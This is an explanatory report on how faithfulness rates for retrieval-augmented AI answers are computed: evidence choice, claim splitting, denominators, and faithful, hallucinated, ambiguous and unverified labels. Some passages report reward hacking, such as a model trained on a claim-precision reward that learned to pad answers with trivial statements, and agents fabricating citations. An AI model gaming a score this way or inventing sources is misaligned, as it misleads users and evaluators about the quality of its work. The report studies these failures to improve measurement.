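# Faithfulness rates for retrieval-augmented answers: counting faithful, hallucinated, ambiguous and unverified claims

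## What a faithfulness rate measures

Some AI systems look things up before they answer. For example, a search engine may fetch web pages and write a summary above its links, and a hospital assistant may fetch clinical guidelines and write advice for a nurse. A faithfulness rate is the share of statements in such answers that the fetched documents support. It gives people who rely on the answers some idea of how often they would find the same thing in the documents themselves. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported on an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support from its cited source. The meaning of such a figure depends on what the analysts counted as a claim, which text they checked it against, and how they treated claims they could not settle.

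### How a system answers from documents

A language model on its own writes from its parameters, the numbers set during training. The information it learned may be out of date or wrong, and will not include a client's files or yesterday's news. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system joined a retriever, which finds passages relevant to a question, to a generator, a language model that writes the answer. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system also converted the question into a vector, then gave the generator the question and the few passages whose vectors matched it best.

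Systems in 2026 still work roughly like this, with more components around each step. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides them into pipelines, where the designer decides in advance when the system searches, and agents, where the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

Neither design forces the model to rely only on the retrieved passages. It can also draw on what it learned in training, so a sentence in the answer can come from either source. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, the first system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A program that could only copy retrieved text would have scored zero on these questions. Some of the correct answers may have followed from clues in the passages,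 but others presumably came from the model's training, which helps accuracy but makes answers harder to trace to a document.

Unwanted departures from the retrieved documents have several causes. The search may return too little, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites a finding by Joren and colleagues that strong models then often make something up instead of declining to answer. Even with the right passage in its input, a model may ignore it, distort it or draw too much from it, according to *EvidentialRAG* (2026). The passage may also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes how a model can then wrongly rely on its training or follow a misleading passage. A faithfulness rate doesn't catch the second error, because the answer still agrees with the documents.

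### Checking an answer, claim by claim

*Faithfulness*, from the documentation of the open-source evaluation toolkit Ragas, gives an example in which a user asks where and when Einstein was born. The retrieved text is a single sentence that describes him as a German-born physicist and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The answer gives his birthplace as Germany and his date of birth as 20 March 1879.

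The retrieved sentence is the evidence, the text used to check the answer. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be checked by itself. This answer contains two: that Einstein was born in Germany, and that he was born on 20 March 1879. The evidence entails a claim if it states or implies it. Here it entails the claim about Germany, because "German-born" implies that Einstein was born in Germany. The claim about the date is a contradiction, because the evidence implies that it is false.

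If the answer had added that Einstein played the violin, the claim would be unsupported, because the evidence would neither imply it nor rule it out. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that evaluations of this kind typically sort text into the same classes, called entailment, contradiction and neutral. Separating contradicted claims from unsupported ones is useful in medicine. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, distinguishes contradictions, such as a wrong dose, from clinical claims that merely go beyond the document. It does not count omissions or refusals as unfaithful, because they make no claims.

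The judge is the person or model that assigns the verdict, such as a midwife consulting the guideline. In automatic evaluation, the judge is often another language model. The sample code in the Ragas documentation, for example, uses GPT-4o mini.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, set out the basic calculation. A first prompt instructs a language model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. A second prompt supplies the retrieved text and the list of statements, and asks for a brief explanation and then a Yes or No for each one. The score is

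$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of statements and $|V|$ is the number that the judge marked as supported. The Einstein answer has two statements and one Yes, so it scores 0.5.

Es and colleagues designed the Ragas faithfulness score to work without a correct answer, because people who build such systems seldom have one. To test it, they took 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events and had ChatGPT answer one question per page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Human annotators picked the more faithful answer of each pair, and the Ragas score matched their choice 95% of the time. When the researchers instead asked ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10 without splitting it into claims, agreement fell to 72%. That is a decent argument for working claim by claim. It is weaker evidence that the individual verdicts are right, because when events are too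 recent for the model's training, it is not hard to tell an answer written from the page from one written without it.

Small changes in the judge's instructions also change what the score measures. *WinSyn* (2026) describes a pipeline for testing question answering in companies. Its judge may call a claim partially supported, which earns half a point, and must accept common knowledge as supported. If an answer says that Paris is in France and the retrieved text never mentions it, that claim would lower the answer's score under the original Ragas prompt but raise it under the *WinSyn* prompt unless the score was already perfect.

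### Faithful and true are different things

The calculation compares an answer with a text and does not check whether the text is right. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, advised people to eat a rock a day and to put glue on pizza. In its post *AI Overviews*, Google traced the rock advice to a satirical article republished on a geological software company's website, and gave the glue advice as an example of what joke posts on discussion forums can lead to. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages.

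So a claim can be faithful or unfaithful, and separately true or false. In the table below, the claims about Einstein are checked against the one-sentence evidence from the Ragas example.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. (The evidence gives this date.) | People should eat one rock a day. (The retrieved page recommended it, as satire.) |
| **Unfaithful** | Einstein was born in Ulm. (He was, but the evidence names no town.) | Einstein was born on 20 March 1879. (The evidence gives a different date.) |

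False evidence can slip into answers unnoticed, and it can also displace correct information that the model would otherwise have given. Pham Van and Tran took questions that two models answered correctly on their own and gave the models context in which the key fact was wrong. The models then answered correctly only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly declined to answer rather than repeat the false fact, and it gave a wrong answer about a fifth of the time.

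Researchers disagree about how to classify the claim about Ulm. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a true statement should not be called a hallucination just because the retrieved text lacks it. In their data, 91.0% of one small model's claims were true but only 37.3% were faithful. The gap is partly due to their prompt, which told the model to take half its details from its own knowledge, so the figures are not an estimate for ordinary systems. They still show that one rate is a poor guide to the other.

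There is a practical reason for the stricter usage. Es and colleagues want the retrieved text to justify the answer, and they mention law, where the information keeps changing. A lawyer who cannot find a statement in the file has to research it from scratch, whether or not it is true. A faithfulness rate is meant for that kind of reader, so it counts the claim about Ulm as hallucinated.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "faithfulness", which sources define differently. Malin and colleagues define it as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which combines factual accuracy with agreement with the source. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the Ragas formula but then describes a different property, whether an explanation reflects the real causes of a model's output. A claim can match a passage perfectly even if the model would have written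 it without the passage, and Tang and colleagues warn that a citation may only attach a source to something the model had already learned. To test whether the passage affected the answer, researchers have to remove it, or replace it with one that contradicts it, and see whether the answer changes.

### Why supported and unsupported are not enough

The Ragas prompt allows only a Yes or a No, but some claims fit neither. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, the retrieved passage states that the chestnut harvest typically spans up to five weeks and that most of the nuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. The model's claim was that this ripening window is the best time to harvest. The passage does not quite state that, though a reasonable person might well infer it. Such cases are common enough to matter. Two people who independently labelled 100 claims from the same study for faithfulness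 agreed on 78.

A judge with only two options has to label ambiguous claims as either faithful or not faithful, and the instructions often decide which. The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), written for summaries, includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". This rule is sensible for a cautious evaluator, but the resulting rate mixes invented statements with debatable ones, and readers can't separate them afterwards. The half point in *WinSyn* has a similar defect, because a score of 0.5 could mean that half the claims had full support or that every claim had partial support.

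Other checks can't be completed because a link is dead, a page is behind a paywall, or the judge model returns something other than a verdict. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes an audit of the search engine Perplexity in which 34.7% of 1,826 citations led to pages that either would not open or contained none of the cited figures. That percentage combines pages without the figures, which count against the claim, with pages that would not open, which are no evidence either way.

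Unsettled claims can also far outnumber errors. *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an audit that found 24 incorrect claims about 182 businesses and left another 479 unconfirmed. If one in twenty of those 479 were wrong, the number of errors would roughly double. The audit measured truth, not faithfulness, but the same arithmetic applies to faithfulness rates.

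This report distinguishes these situations with four labels, using working definitions because the literature has no standard four-label scheme. A claim is faithful if the evidence states or implies it, whether or not it is true. It is hallucinated if the judge completed the check and the evidence contradicts the claim or does not support it. It is ambiguous if the judge completed the check but more than one label is defensible, as in the chestnut example. It is unverified if nobody completed the check.

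### Rates for claims and rates for answers

Once the claims are labeled, an evaluator can calculate two kinds of rate. A claim-level rate is the share of claims that carry a given label. A response-level rate is the share of whole answers that meet some condition, such as containing at least one hallucinated claim. The Ragas documentation uses both ideas. The Einstein answer scores 0.5 at the claim level, but it is not a faithful response because that requires support for every claim.

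Headlines seldom make clear what a rate is a share of. Petrova's figure for Google and Rijo's figure for OpenAI are both one in nine, but Petrova's is a share of claims, while Rijo's is the share of businesses for which auditors found at least one wrong claim. Since an auditor can check many claims about one business, the share of wrong claims behind Rijo's figure may be much smaller.

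## Choosing the evidence and splitting the answer into claims

Before labeling anything, an evaluator has to decide which text to check the answer against and how to split the answer into claims. Either decision can greatly change the faithfulness rate, even if the answers stay the same.

### Four choices of evidence

The Ragas score and *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both check claims against everything the system retrieved for the question. This suits a developer who wants to know whether the model kept to its input.

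An evaluator can instead check each claim against only the passages the answer cites for it. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes a looser test, which a claim passes if any retrieved passage supports it, from strict citation accuracy, which requires support from the cited source. The strict test is closer to what a reader experiences when following a link.

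An evaluator can also check claims against the full source documents. Retrieved passages are usually excerpts, and the rest of a document may support a claim that the excerpt leaves open or contradict one that the excerpt supports. Finally, an evaluator can compare claims with a reference answer, a correct answer prepared in advance, but this mostly measures correctness rather than faithfulness.

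One claim can get different labels under these choices. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the retrieved text has four sentences: (1) only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension; (2) only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity; (3) the trial lasts 14 days; and (4) eligible users may request one extension of seven days. The claim is that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension of the free trial. The citation, the extra clause and the reference answer in the table are hypothetical.

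| Evidence | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All retrieved passages | All four sentences | Faithful |
| Cited passage only | The sentence about one seven-day extension | Hallucinated (unsupported, because it doesn't say who is eligible or for which plan) |
| Full source document | The four sentences and a later clause that withdraws the extension | Hallucinated (contradicted) |
| Reference answer | "The free trial lasts 14 days." | Hallucinated (unsupported) |

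Even when the evidence includes every retrieved passage, the judge has to read the passages together. Yu and colleagues' pipeline first checks each claim against small overlapping windows of text. With two sentences per window, no window supports this claim, and only a second check against the whole text gives the right label.

A reference answer is more informative when combined with the retrieved passages. In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) check every claim against both. If neither supports a claim, they call it a hallucination. If only the reference answer supports it, they call it self-knowledge, because the model must have supplied it. Both count as hallucinated in a faithfulness rate. Suppose the passages support 80 of 100 claims and the reference answer supports 12 of the other 20. The hallucination rate is then 8% by Ru and colleagues' definition and 20% when measuring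 faithfulness. The claims they call "incorrect", which the reference answer doesn't support, may also include true details that its writer left out.

### Uncited claims and truncated passages

An evaluator who checks only cited passages needs a rule for claims that cite nothing. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a shared evaluation in which human assessors checked each sentence against the first passage it cited. A sentence with no citation automatically counted as having no support. In their worked example of three sentences, one has full support (1 point), one has partial support (half a point), and the last has no citation. The total of 1.5 points gives a score of 0.75 when divided by the two citations and 0.5 when divided by the three sentences.

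This rule can reverse a comparison. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared an ordinary retrieval system over 24 research papers with an agent that browses a wiki a model had compiled from the same papers. The judge found 12.1% of the retrieval system's cited claims unsupported, and 7.1% of the wiki agent's. But the wiki agent left more of its claims uncited. When uncited claims were counted as unsupported, the rates were 22.7% for the retrieval system and 29.1% for the wiki agent.

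The judge also needs the full text of the evidence. At first, Cochran's script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. The retrieval system's passages were about 2,500 characters long, so the cut affected 128 of its 132 cited claims. The wiki excerpts were only about 430 characters long, so they were not cut. With the full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts changed, and the share of these claims with full support rose from 18.9% to 53.8%. The wiki agent's share rose only from 40.2% to 41.5%, so the retrieval system went from scoring well below the wiki agent to scoring above it.

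Some of those changes were noise, since a rerun with the cut still in place changed 19 verdicts. But the supported share in that rerun was still only 22.7%, so the cut explains most of the difference. Neither set of figures is a very reliable measure of the two systems, because even the corrected judge agreed with one human annotator on only 69 of 100 claims and with another on 65. The wiki agent's evidence was also itself a model's summary of the papers, so a claim could match the wiki even if both were wrong about the original paper.

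Partial evidence does not always matter this much. *Peerify* (2026) describes tests of claims from peer reviews against the papers under review, using either the full paper or retrieved passages. On one set of more interpretive claims, the model o4-mini scored 0.245 with the full paper and between 0.234 and 0.244 with passages. All of these scores are low, so the claims may have been too hard for the model with either kind of evidence. The prompt also wrongly described its input as the full text even when it contained only passages, so a judge may treat something as missing from the paper when it is only missing from the excerpts.

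### How finely to split the answer

In automatic evaluation, a language model called the extractor usually writes the list of claims. Yu and colleagues show their extractor only the answer, so that the evidence can't influence how it words the claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no clear end, so defining a claim as "the smallest statement that can be checked by itself" is less precise than it sounds. For example, a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York divides naturally into one claim per state, but an extractor could also write that at least one state has such a ban, or that California exists.

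Extractors differ in how finely they split a sentence into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three extractors on a sentence that gives France's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the sentence as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. RefChecker writes separate claims for the population, the year and the exclusion. TriQua, the paper's own extractor, writes one claim with the year and the exclusion attached as qualifiers, and scores each part.

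From the same 200 GPT-4 answers, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims, TriQua 10,032 and VeriScore 10,686. RefChecker split the France sentence more finely than VeriScore but found about half as many claims overall, so a single example does not reliably predict the size of the denominator. The gap also depends on the text. On 157 short biographies, all three counts fell between 3,253 and 3,567.

To see how this affects the rate, suppose an assistant describes an employer's parental leave policy in four sentences. The policy supports everything in the description except the deadline, which should be twelve months.

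| Sentence as one claim | Finer claims |
|---|---|
| Full-time and part-time staff get 16 weeks of paid leave. | Full-time staff get leave. Part-time staff get leave. The leave lasts 16 weeks. The leave is paid. |
| Staff must apply in writing to their manager and to HR. | Staff must apply in writing. Staff must apply to their manager. Staff must apply to HR. |
| The leave must begin within six months of the birth. **(Wrong)** | The leave must begin within six months of the birth. **(Wrong)** |
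| Staff can take the leave in one block or two. | Staff can take the leave in one block. Staff can take the leave in two blocks. |

The rate of hallucinated claims is

$$H = \frac{e}{n}$$

where $e$ is the number of hallucinated claims and $n$ is the number of claims. With one claim per sentence, $H = 1/4$, or 25%. With the finer claims, $H = 1/10$, or 10%. The answer and its one error are the same.

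Finer splitting can also raise the hallucination rate. If part-time staff were not eligible for leave, an extractor might write separate claims about their eligibility, the length of their leave and their pay, turning one mistake in the answer into three hallucinated claims.

There is no agreed best size for a claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that it depends on the model doing the checking. Liu and colleagues gave a strong model short claims together with the evidence, and it did slightly better when the claims were not split further. It scored 86.2 on F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections, against 85.9 with the best of the three extractors. But checking a whole sentence does not show which part of it is wrong. A sentence also usually contains several claims. In *Averaging Bias*, 4,903 summary sentences became 23,121 claims, or 4.7 per sentence.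 Rates per sentence are therefore not comparable with rates per claim, and rates from different extractors are not comparable with each other.

### Pronouns and missing context

A claim often loses information when the extractor takes it out of its paragraph. For example, "He moved there in 1933" can't be checked without knowing who moved and where. Yu and colleagues have their extractor replace pronouns and keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping any of these can change the claim's meaning.

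A claim can look complete and still lack context that a judge needs. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, an answer describes a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a judge might reject it after finding a document in which he opposes healthcare regulation, even though that document doesn't conflict with the answer.

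Written rules can introduce such gaps too. The extraction prompt in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) puts the date of a medical event in one claim and leaves it out of the others about that event, so that one wrong date doesn't make several claims wrong. But if a patient has had the same blood test five times, a result without a date could match the wrong test.

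An extractor can also add information that is not in the source text, as Liu and colleagues found VeriScore sometimes did. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, puts inferred context in square brackets so that a reviewer can see what it added, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

If a sentence can be read in two ways and the context doesn't show which is meant, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with the models tested. Dropping them is reasonable for fact-checking, where a wrong guess wastes effort. An evaluator calculating a faithfulness rate should at least count the dropped sentences, because otherwise a system can shrink the rate's denominator by writing vaguely.

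### Opinions, hedges, refusals and questions

Much of a typical answer makes no factual claim. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, three annotators read 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers and found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences.

The simplest rule for opinions is to leave them out but keep any facts stated in the same sentence. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" then gives two claims, one about the stars and one about the stripes. If the answer attributes an opinion to someone, the attribution is a factual claim. For example, a judge can check "The reviewer found the hotel noisy" against the review.

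Hedges should stay in the claim. If the evidence describes drowsiness in some patients, "the drug may cause drowsiness" is faithful, but the same claim without "may" is at best debatable.

Refusals such as "I can't answer that" and closing questions such as "Would you like more detail?" yield no claims. "The documents do not mention refunds" looks like a refusal but makes a claim about the documents, and the judge needs all of the retrieved text to check it.

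The meaning of some fragments depends on the surrounding text. Metropolitansky and Larson mention a list item that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources". It could be advice or a report of something a company has done, and the extractor can tell which only from the line that introduces the list.

Evaluators sometimes exclude facts as well. The health-records prompt omits doctors' names and other administrative details as clinically irrelevant. This focuses the count on clinical facts, but an answer's score would not drop if it sent a patient to the wrong doctor.

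### Testing the extractor

If the extractor misreports the answer, the judge may penalize the system for a claim that wasn't in its answer. Metropolitansky and Larson test for such extraction errors in three ways, all on the Copilot answers.

Their entailment test checks whether the answer makes the claim, treating the answer as the evidence. GPT-4o compared each claim with its source sentence, the surrounding text and the user's question. The researchers labeled 80 claims themselves and disagreed with GPT-4o on five.

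The coverage test measures whether the claims include the verifiable parts of a sentence and leave out the rest. A model first breaks the sentence into elements, such as a flag's stars, its stripes and its being iconic, and marks each as verifiable or not. The extractor is right about a verifiable element if its claims include it, and about an unverifiable element if they don't explicitly include it.

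The context test addresses the John Smith problem. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the researchers search the web for evidence on both versions. A claim passes if it was missing no context, or if the missing context did not make the check give a wrong result.

| Extractor | Claims in the entailment test | Entailed by the answer | Elements handled correctly | Passed the context test (Google search) |
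|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer (see the entailment column), so a system with no hallucinations could still appear to have some. This is a concern for anyone measuring a low hallucination rate.

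Coverage varied even more. DnD extracted claims from about 97% of the sentences in which annotators had found no factual claim, while VeriScore extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that did contain one. DnD therefore adds opinions and filler to the denominator, and VeriScore can miss real errors. Claimify had the best balance, but the researchers who developed it also designed the tests, and they used only one set of answers. The differences on the context test were small, and with Bing as the search engine, Claimify's lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant.

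Manual checks have been more reassuring. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. All but one were true to the answer, 397 made sense on their own, and the extractor missed only three claims. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 text segments, most of them minor. Correcting the faulty splits changed the average score over all 120 segments by 0.006. A good extractor therefore adds little error on suitable text, but someone has to read a sample to confirm this.

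### Padding and duplicate claims

The rate $H = e/n$ falls when $n$ increases and $e$ stays the same. If the assistant in the parental leave example added six obvious statements that the policy supports, the rate per sentence would fall from 25% to 10%, but the deadline would still be wrong.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Core* that padding can inflate factual precision, the share of claims that a knowledge source supports. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is human can get a perfect score. They trained models to write obvious or repetitive text, and these models easily scored above 80% without producing anything substantial. The *WinSyn* rule that common knowledge counts as supported makes padding even easier.

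A model can learn to pad its answers without anyone intending it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it according to its VeriScore result, which is based on the share of supported claims. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to approximate human preferences, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. Chen and colleagues found that the model could earn reward with correct but irrelevant information and with vague statements that were trivially true. Their experiment measured truth instead of faithfulness, but any score that divides by the number of claims creates the same incentive.

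Jiang and colleagues propose filtering the claims after extraction and before checking. The filter keeps a set in which no claim implies another, and gives priority to claims that are hard to guess from the topic alone. If an answer says that Michael Collins was the command module pilot on Apollo 11, the filter removes the separate claim that he was a pilot. The drawback is that the rate also depends on a model's estimate of what is informative. A simpler precaution is to publish the average number of claims per answer next to the rate, so that readers can at least see when that average jumps.

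Extractors also create duplicates. Liu and colleagues describe a sentence about Ronaldo, who played for Corinthians and won two competitions there. TriQua may attach the club to both victories, which gives four units for three facts. If the club is wrong, the hallucination rate is 2/4 (50%) with the duplicate and 1/3 (33%) without it. Removing exact copies is easy but catches few duplicates. Metropolitansky and Larson removed only 452 of 73,681 claims that way. Finding paraphrases requires checking whether the claims imply each other.

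### Answers with no claims

If an answer consists only of a refusal or a question, $e$ and $n$ are both zero and the rate, 0/0, is undefined. Software may still report it as 0, 1 or a blank, and an evaluator who averages over answers has to know which.

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions with an average faithfulness score of 0.90 and refuses the other 20. If refusals score 1, the average is 0.92. If they score 0, it is 0.72, and if the evaluator leaves them out, it stays at 0.90. Scoring refusals as 1 rewards refusing, and scoring them as 0 treats a refusal like a fully hallucinated answer. Leaving them out and reporting their number separately avoids both problems.

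*It's All Training* (2026), which compares models' knowledge of Wikipedia topics, drops a topic from a paired comparison if either model has a zero denominator. This is fair to both models on the remaining topics, but if one model declines all the hard topics, the comparison covers only the easy ones. The number of dropped topics should appear beside the result.

An empty list can also mean that the extractor failed. The evaluator should rerun such cases and, if extraction fails again, record the answer as unprocessed rather than as a refusal.

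### Rules to write down before counting

Cochran registered the main comparison in advance but added the claim-level analysis afterward, and the truncation error came to light only through a check against human labels. For that check, Cochran had fixed a pass mark beforehand, and the judge missed it. Settling such rules early makes it harder to choose, even unconsciously, the version that flatters a favored system. An evaluator should write down:

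1. Which text is the evidence, where the saved copy is, and how to confirm that the judge receives all of it.
2. Whether a claim without a citation counts as unsupported or stays out of the denominator, if the evidence is the cited passages.
3. Which extractor and prompt to use for every system, with a few sample sentences split to the intended size.
4. What context the extractor may add, where it may take it from, and how it marks the addition.
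5. Which kinds of text yield no claims, and how to record sentences with more than one reading.
6. When two claims count as duplicates, and whether common knowledge needs support from the evidence.
7. What happens to answers with no claims, and how to tell refusals from extraction failures.
8. How many extracted claims a person will read against the original answers, and how many errors would mean fixing the extractor and starting again.

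## Giving each claim one of four labels

Once the evaluator has chosen the evidence and the extractor has listed the claims, the judge can label each claim by answering three questions in order:

1. Did the judge complete the check? If not, the claim is unverified.
2. Is more than one label defensible? If so, the claim is ambiguous.
3. Does the evidence state or imply the claim? If so, the claim is faithful. Otherwise it is hallucinated, and the judge also records whether the evidence contradicts the claim or just doesn't support it.

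If a dead link, a cut-off passage or a failure of the judge model prevents the check, the evaluator should fix the problem and try again before labeling the claim "unverified".

The second question is easy to abuse, because a judge can call any difficult claim ambiguous. One safeguard is to make the judge write down two reasonable readings and the label that each one leads to. If both readings lead to the same label, the claim gets that label. For example, if it's unclear whether the evidence contradicts a claim or merely omits it, the claim isn't ambiguous, because it is hallucinated either way.

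That last rule avoids many pointless disputes. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) examined claims that experts had compared with scientific abstracts. When an abstract lacked some of the information in a claim, the experts sometimes labeled the claim "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable", even when their written reasons were almost identical. These cases were unusually hard because the organizers had built the test from claims on which an expert and a model had disagreed.

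| Label | Definition | What a reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The evidence states or implies the claim, whether or not the claim is true. | Rely on the claim as a report of the source. |
| Hallucinated (contradicted) | The evidence implies that the claim is false. | Correct the claim from the source. |
| Hallucinated (unsupported) | The evidence neither implies the claim nor rules it out. | Discard the claim, or find another source for it. |
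| Ambiguous | The judge completed the check, but more than one label is defensible. | Read the passage and decide. |
| Unverified | The judge did not complete the check. | Check the claim elsewhere. |

Papers often use other names for these categories. *HalluGuard* (2025) calls hallucinations "intrinsic" if they contradict the evidence and "extrinsic" if the evidence cannot confirm them. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), which checks spoken legal and clinical claims, uses the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not covered", adapted from FEVER, a widely used fact-checking framework. Definitions of hallucination also differ. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a tool for biomedical answers, counts only contradicted claims as hallucinations, so its rate will usually be lower than one that includes unsupported claims.

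### An answer with ten claims

Suppose an employee asks an assistant how parental leave works. The assistant's answer contains ten claims, and for nine of them it cites the company's leave policy:

> Full-time and part-time staff can take 16 weeks of paid parental leave, in one block or two. Interns and agency workers with one year's service also qualify. Leave must begin within twelve months of the birth. Staff must apply in writing to their manager and to HR.

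For the remaining claim, the assistant cites a separate pay schedule, but the link to it is broken. The evaluator has decided to count only the cited document as evidence for each claim.

| | Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full-time staff can take parental leave. | Faithful | The policy states this. |
| 2 | Part-time staff can take parental leave. | Faithful | The policy states this. |
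| 3 | The leave lasts 16 weeks. | Faithful | The policy states this. |
| 4 | Staff can split the leave into two blocks. | Faithful | The policy states this. |
| 5 | Staff must apply in writing. | Faithful | The policy states this. |
| 6 | Staff must apply to HR as well as to their manager. | Faithful | The policy states this. |
| 7 | The leave must begin within six months of the birth. | Hallucinated (contradicted) | The policy gives twelve months. |
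| 8 | Health insurance continues during the leave. | Hallucinated (unsupported) | The policy doesn't mention insurance. The claim is true, but the information is in a benefits handbook that the answer doesn't cite. |
| 9 | Interns need one year's service to qualify. | Ambiguous | If "with one year's service" applies to interns, the claim is faithful. If it applies only to agency workers, the claim is contradicted. |
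| 10 | Staff receive full pay for the first ten weeks. | Unverified | The judge could not open the pay schedule. |

The answer has six faithful claims, two hallucinated, one ambiguous and one unverified. Claim 7 could harm a parent who believed it and gave up leave that was still available. Claim 8 is harmless, but it does not appear in the policy.

The label for claim 8 also depends on the choice of evidence. If the evidence were every document the answer cites, the judge could not call claim 8 unsupported until somebody checked the pay schedule, which might mention insurance. A judge can often find support or a contradiction in part of the evidence, but has to read all of it to conclude that it contains neither.

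### Why unverified differs from unsupported

A claim is unsupported if it has failed a check, and unverified if the check is incomplete. Claim 10 could get any of the other labels if somebody repairs the link to the pay schedule, but claim 8 will remain unsupported unless the evidence changes.

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of 18 AI agent setups on 230 financial requests, makes this distinction only when auditing claims. An auditing model compares each claim with a record of everything the agent retrieved or calculated. It labels a claim "unsupported" if it searches the whole record and finds too little support, and "incomplete" if it can't finish the search or read the material. The published results combine both labels as "ungrounded". They also use "unverified" differently, for ungrounded claims that outside sources neither confirm nor refute. The procedure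 above would label those claims hallucinated if the auditor had read the whole record.

The two situations can be hard to separate later. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a judge model with web access checked whether works cited by language models existed. In one set of 6,852 citations, it called 188 (2.7%) unverifiable. For 45 of the 188, the judge's explanation mentioned blocked access, such as a publisher's site refusing the request. The true number of blocked cases may be higher, because the judge could have met a barrier without mentioning it.

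Naboulsi also had the judge recheck samples of earlier verdicts. One sample, from a period when the judge had been checking less thoroughly, included 33 "unverifiable" citations. On rechecking, the judge found 14 real and 14 fabricated, and left five as unverifiable. In a sample from an earlier period, the judge changed 29 "unverifiable" verdicts to fabricated and only two to real. The experiment tested whether sources existed, not faithfulness, but it suggests that an evaluator can't safely assume how unverified items would turn out.

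A dead link normally leaves a claim unverified, but further checking sometimes shows that the claim is unsupported. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a research agent's report that correctly mentioned Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys but cited a page that could not be found. The researchers searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed. If they are right, the agent invented the source, and the claim is unsupported. The archive doesn't hold every page, so a missing copy is strong evidence only if it covers the rest of the website well.

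The word "inconclusive" causes similar trouble. Chen and colleagues verified claims against search results using a prompt with three labels: supported, contradicted and inconclusive (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, appendix, section C). The table lists the prompt's three conditions for "inconclusive", followed by a situation that the prompt doesn't mention but that would probably get the same label.

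| Situation | What the procedure would do |
|---|---|
| The search results cannot verify part of the claim. | Label it hallucinated (unsupported). |
| Different results support and contradict the same part of the claim. | Label it ambiguous. |
| The claim has no clear referent, as with "Emily" or "the approach". | Return it to the extractor for repair. |
| The search fails and returns nothing. | Label it unverified. |

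These situations need different responses, but all of them raise the hallucination rate that Chen and colleagues report, because they define it as one minus the share of supported claims. Their main training method instead rewards a model if the judge finds no contradiction anywhere in the answer, so unsupported claims don't lower the reward. An "inconclusive" claim can therefore count as an error in the evaluation but not in training.

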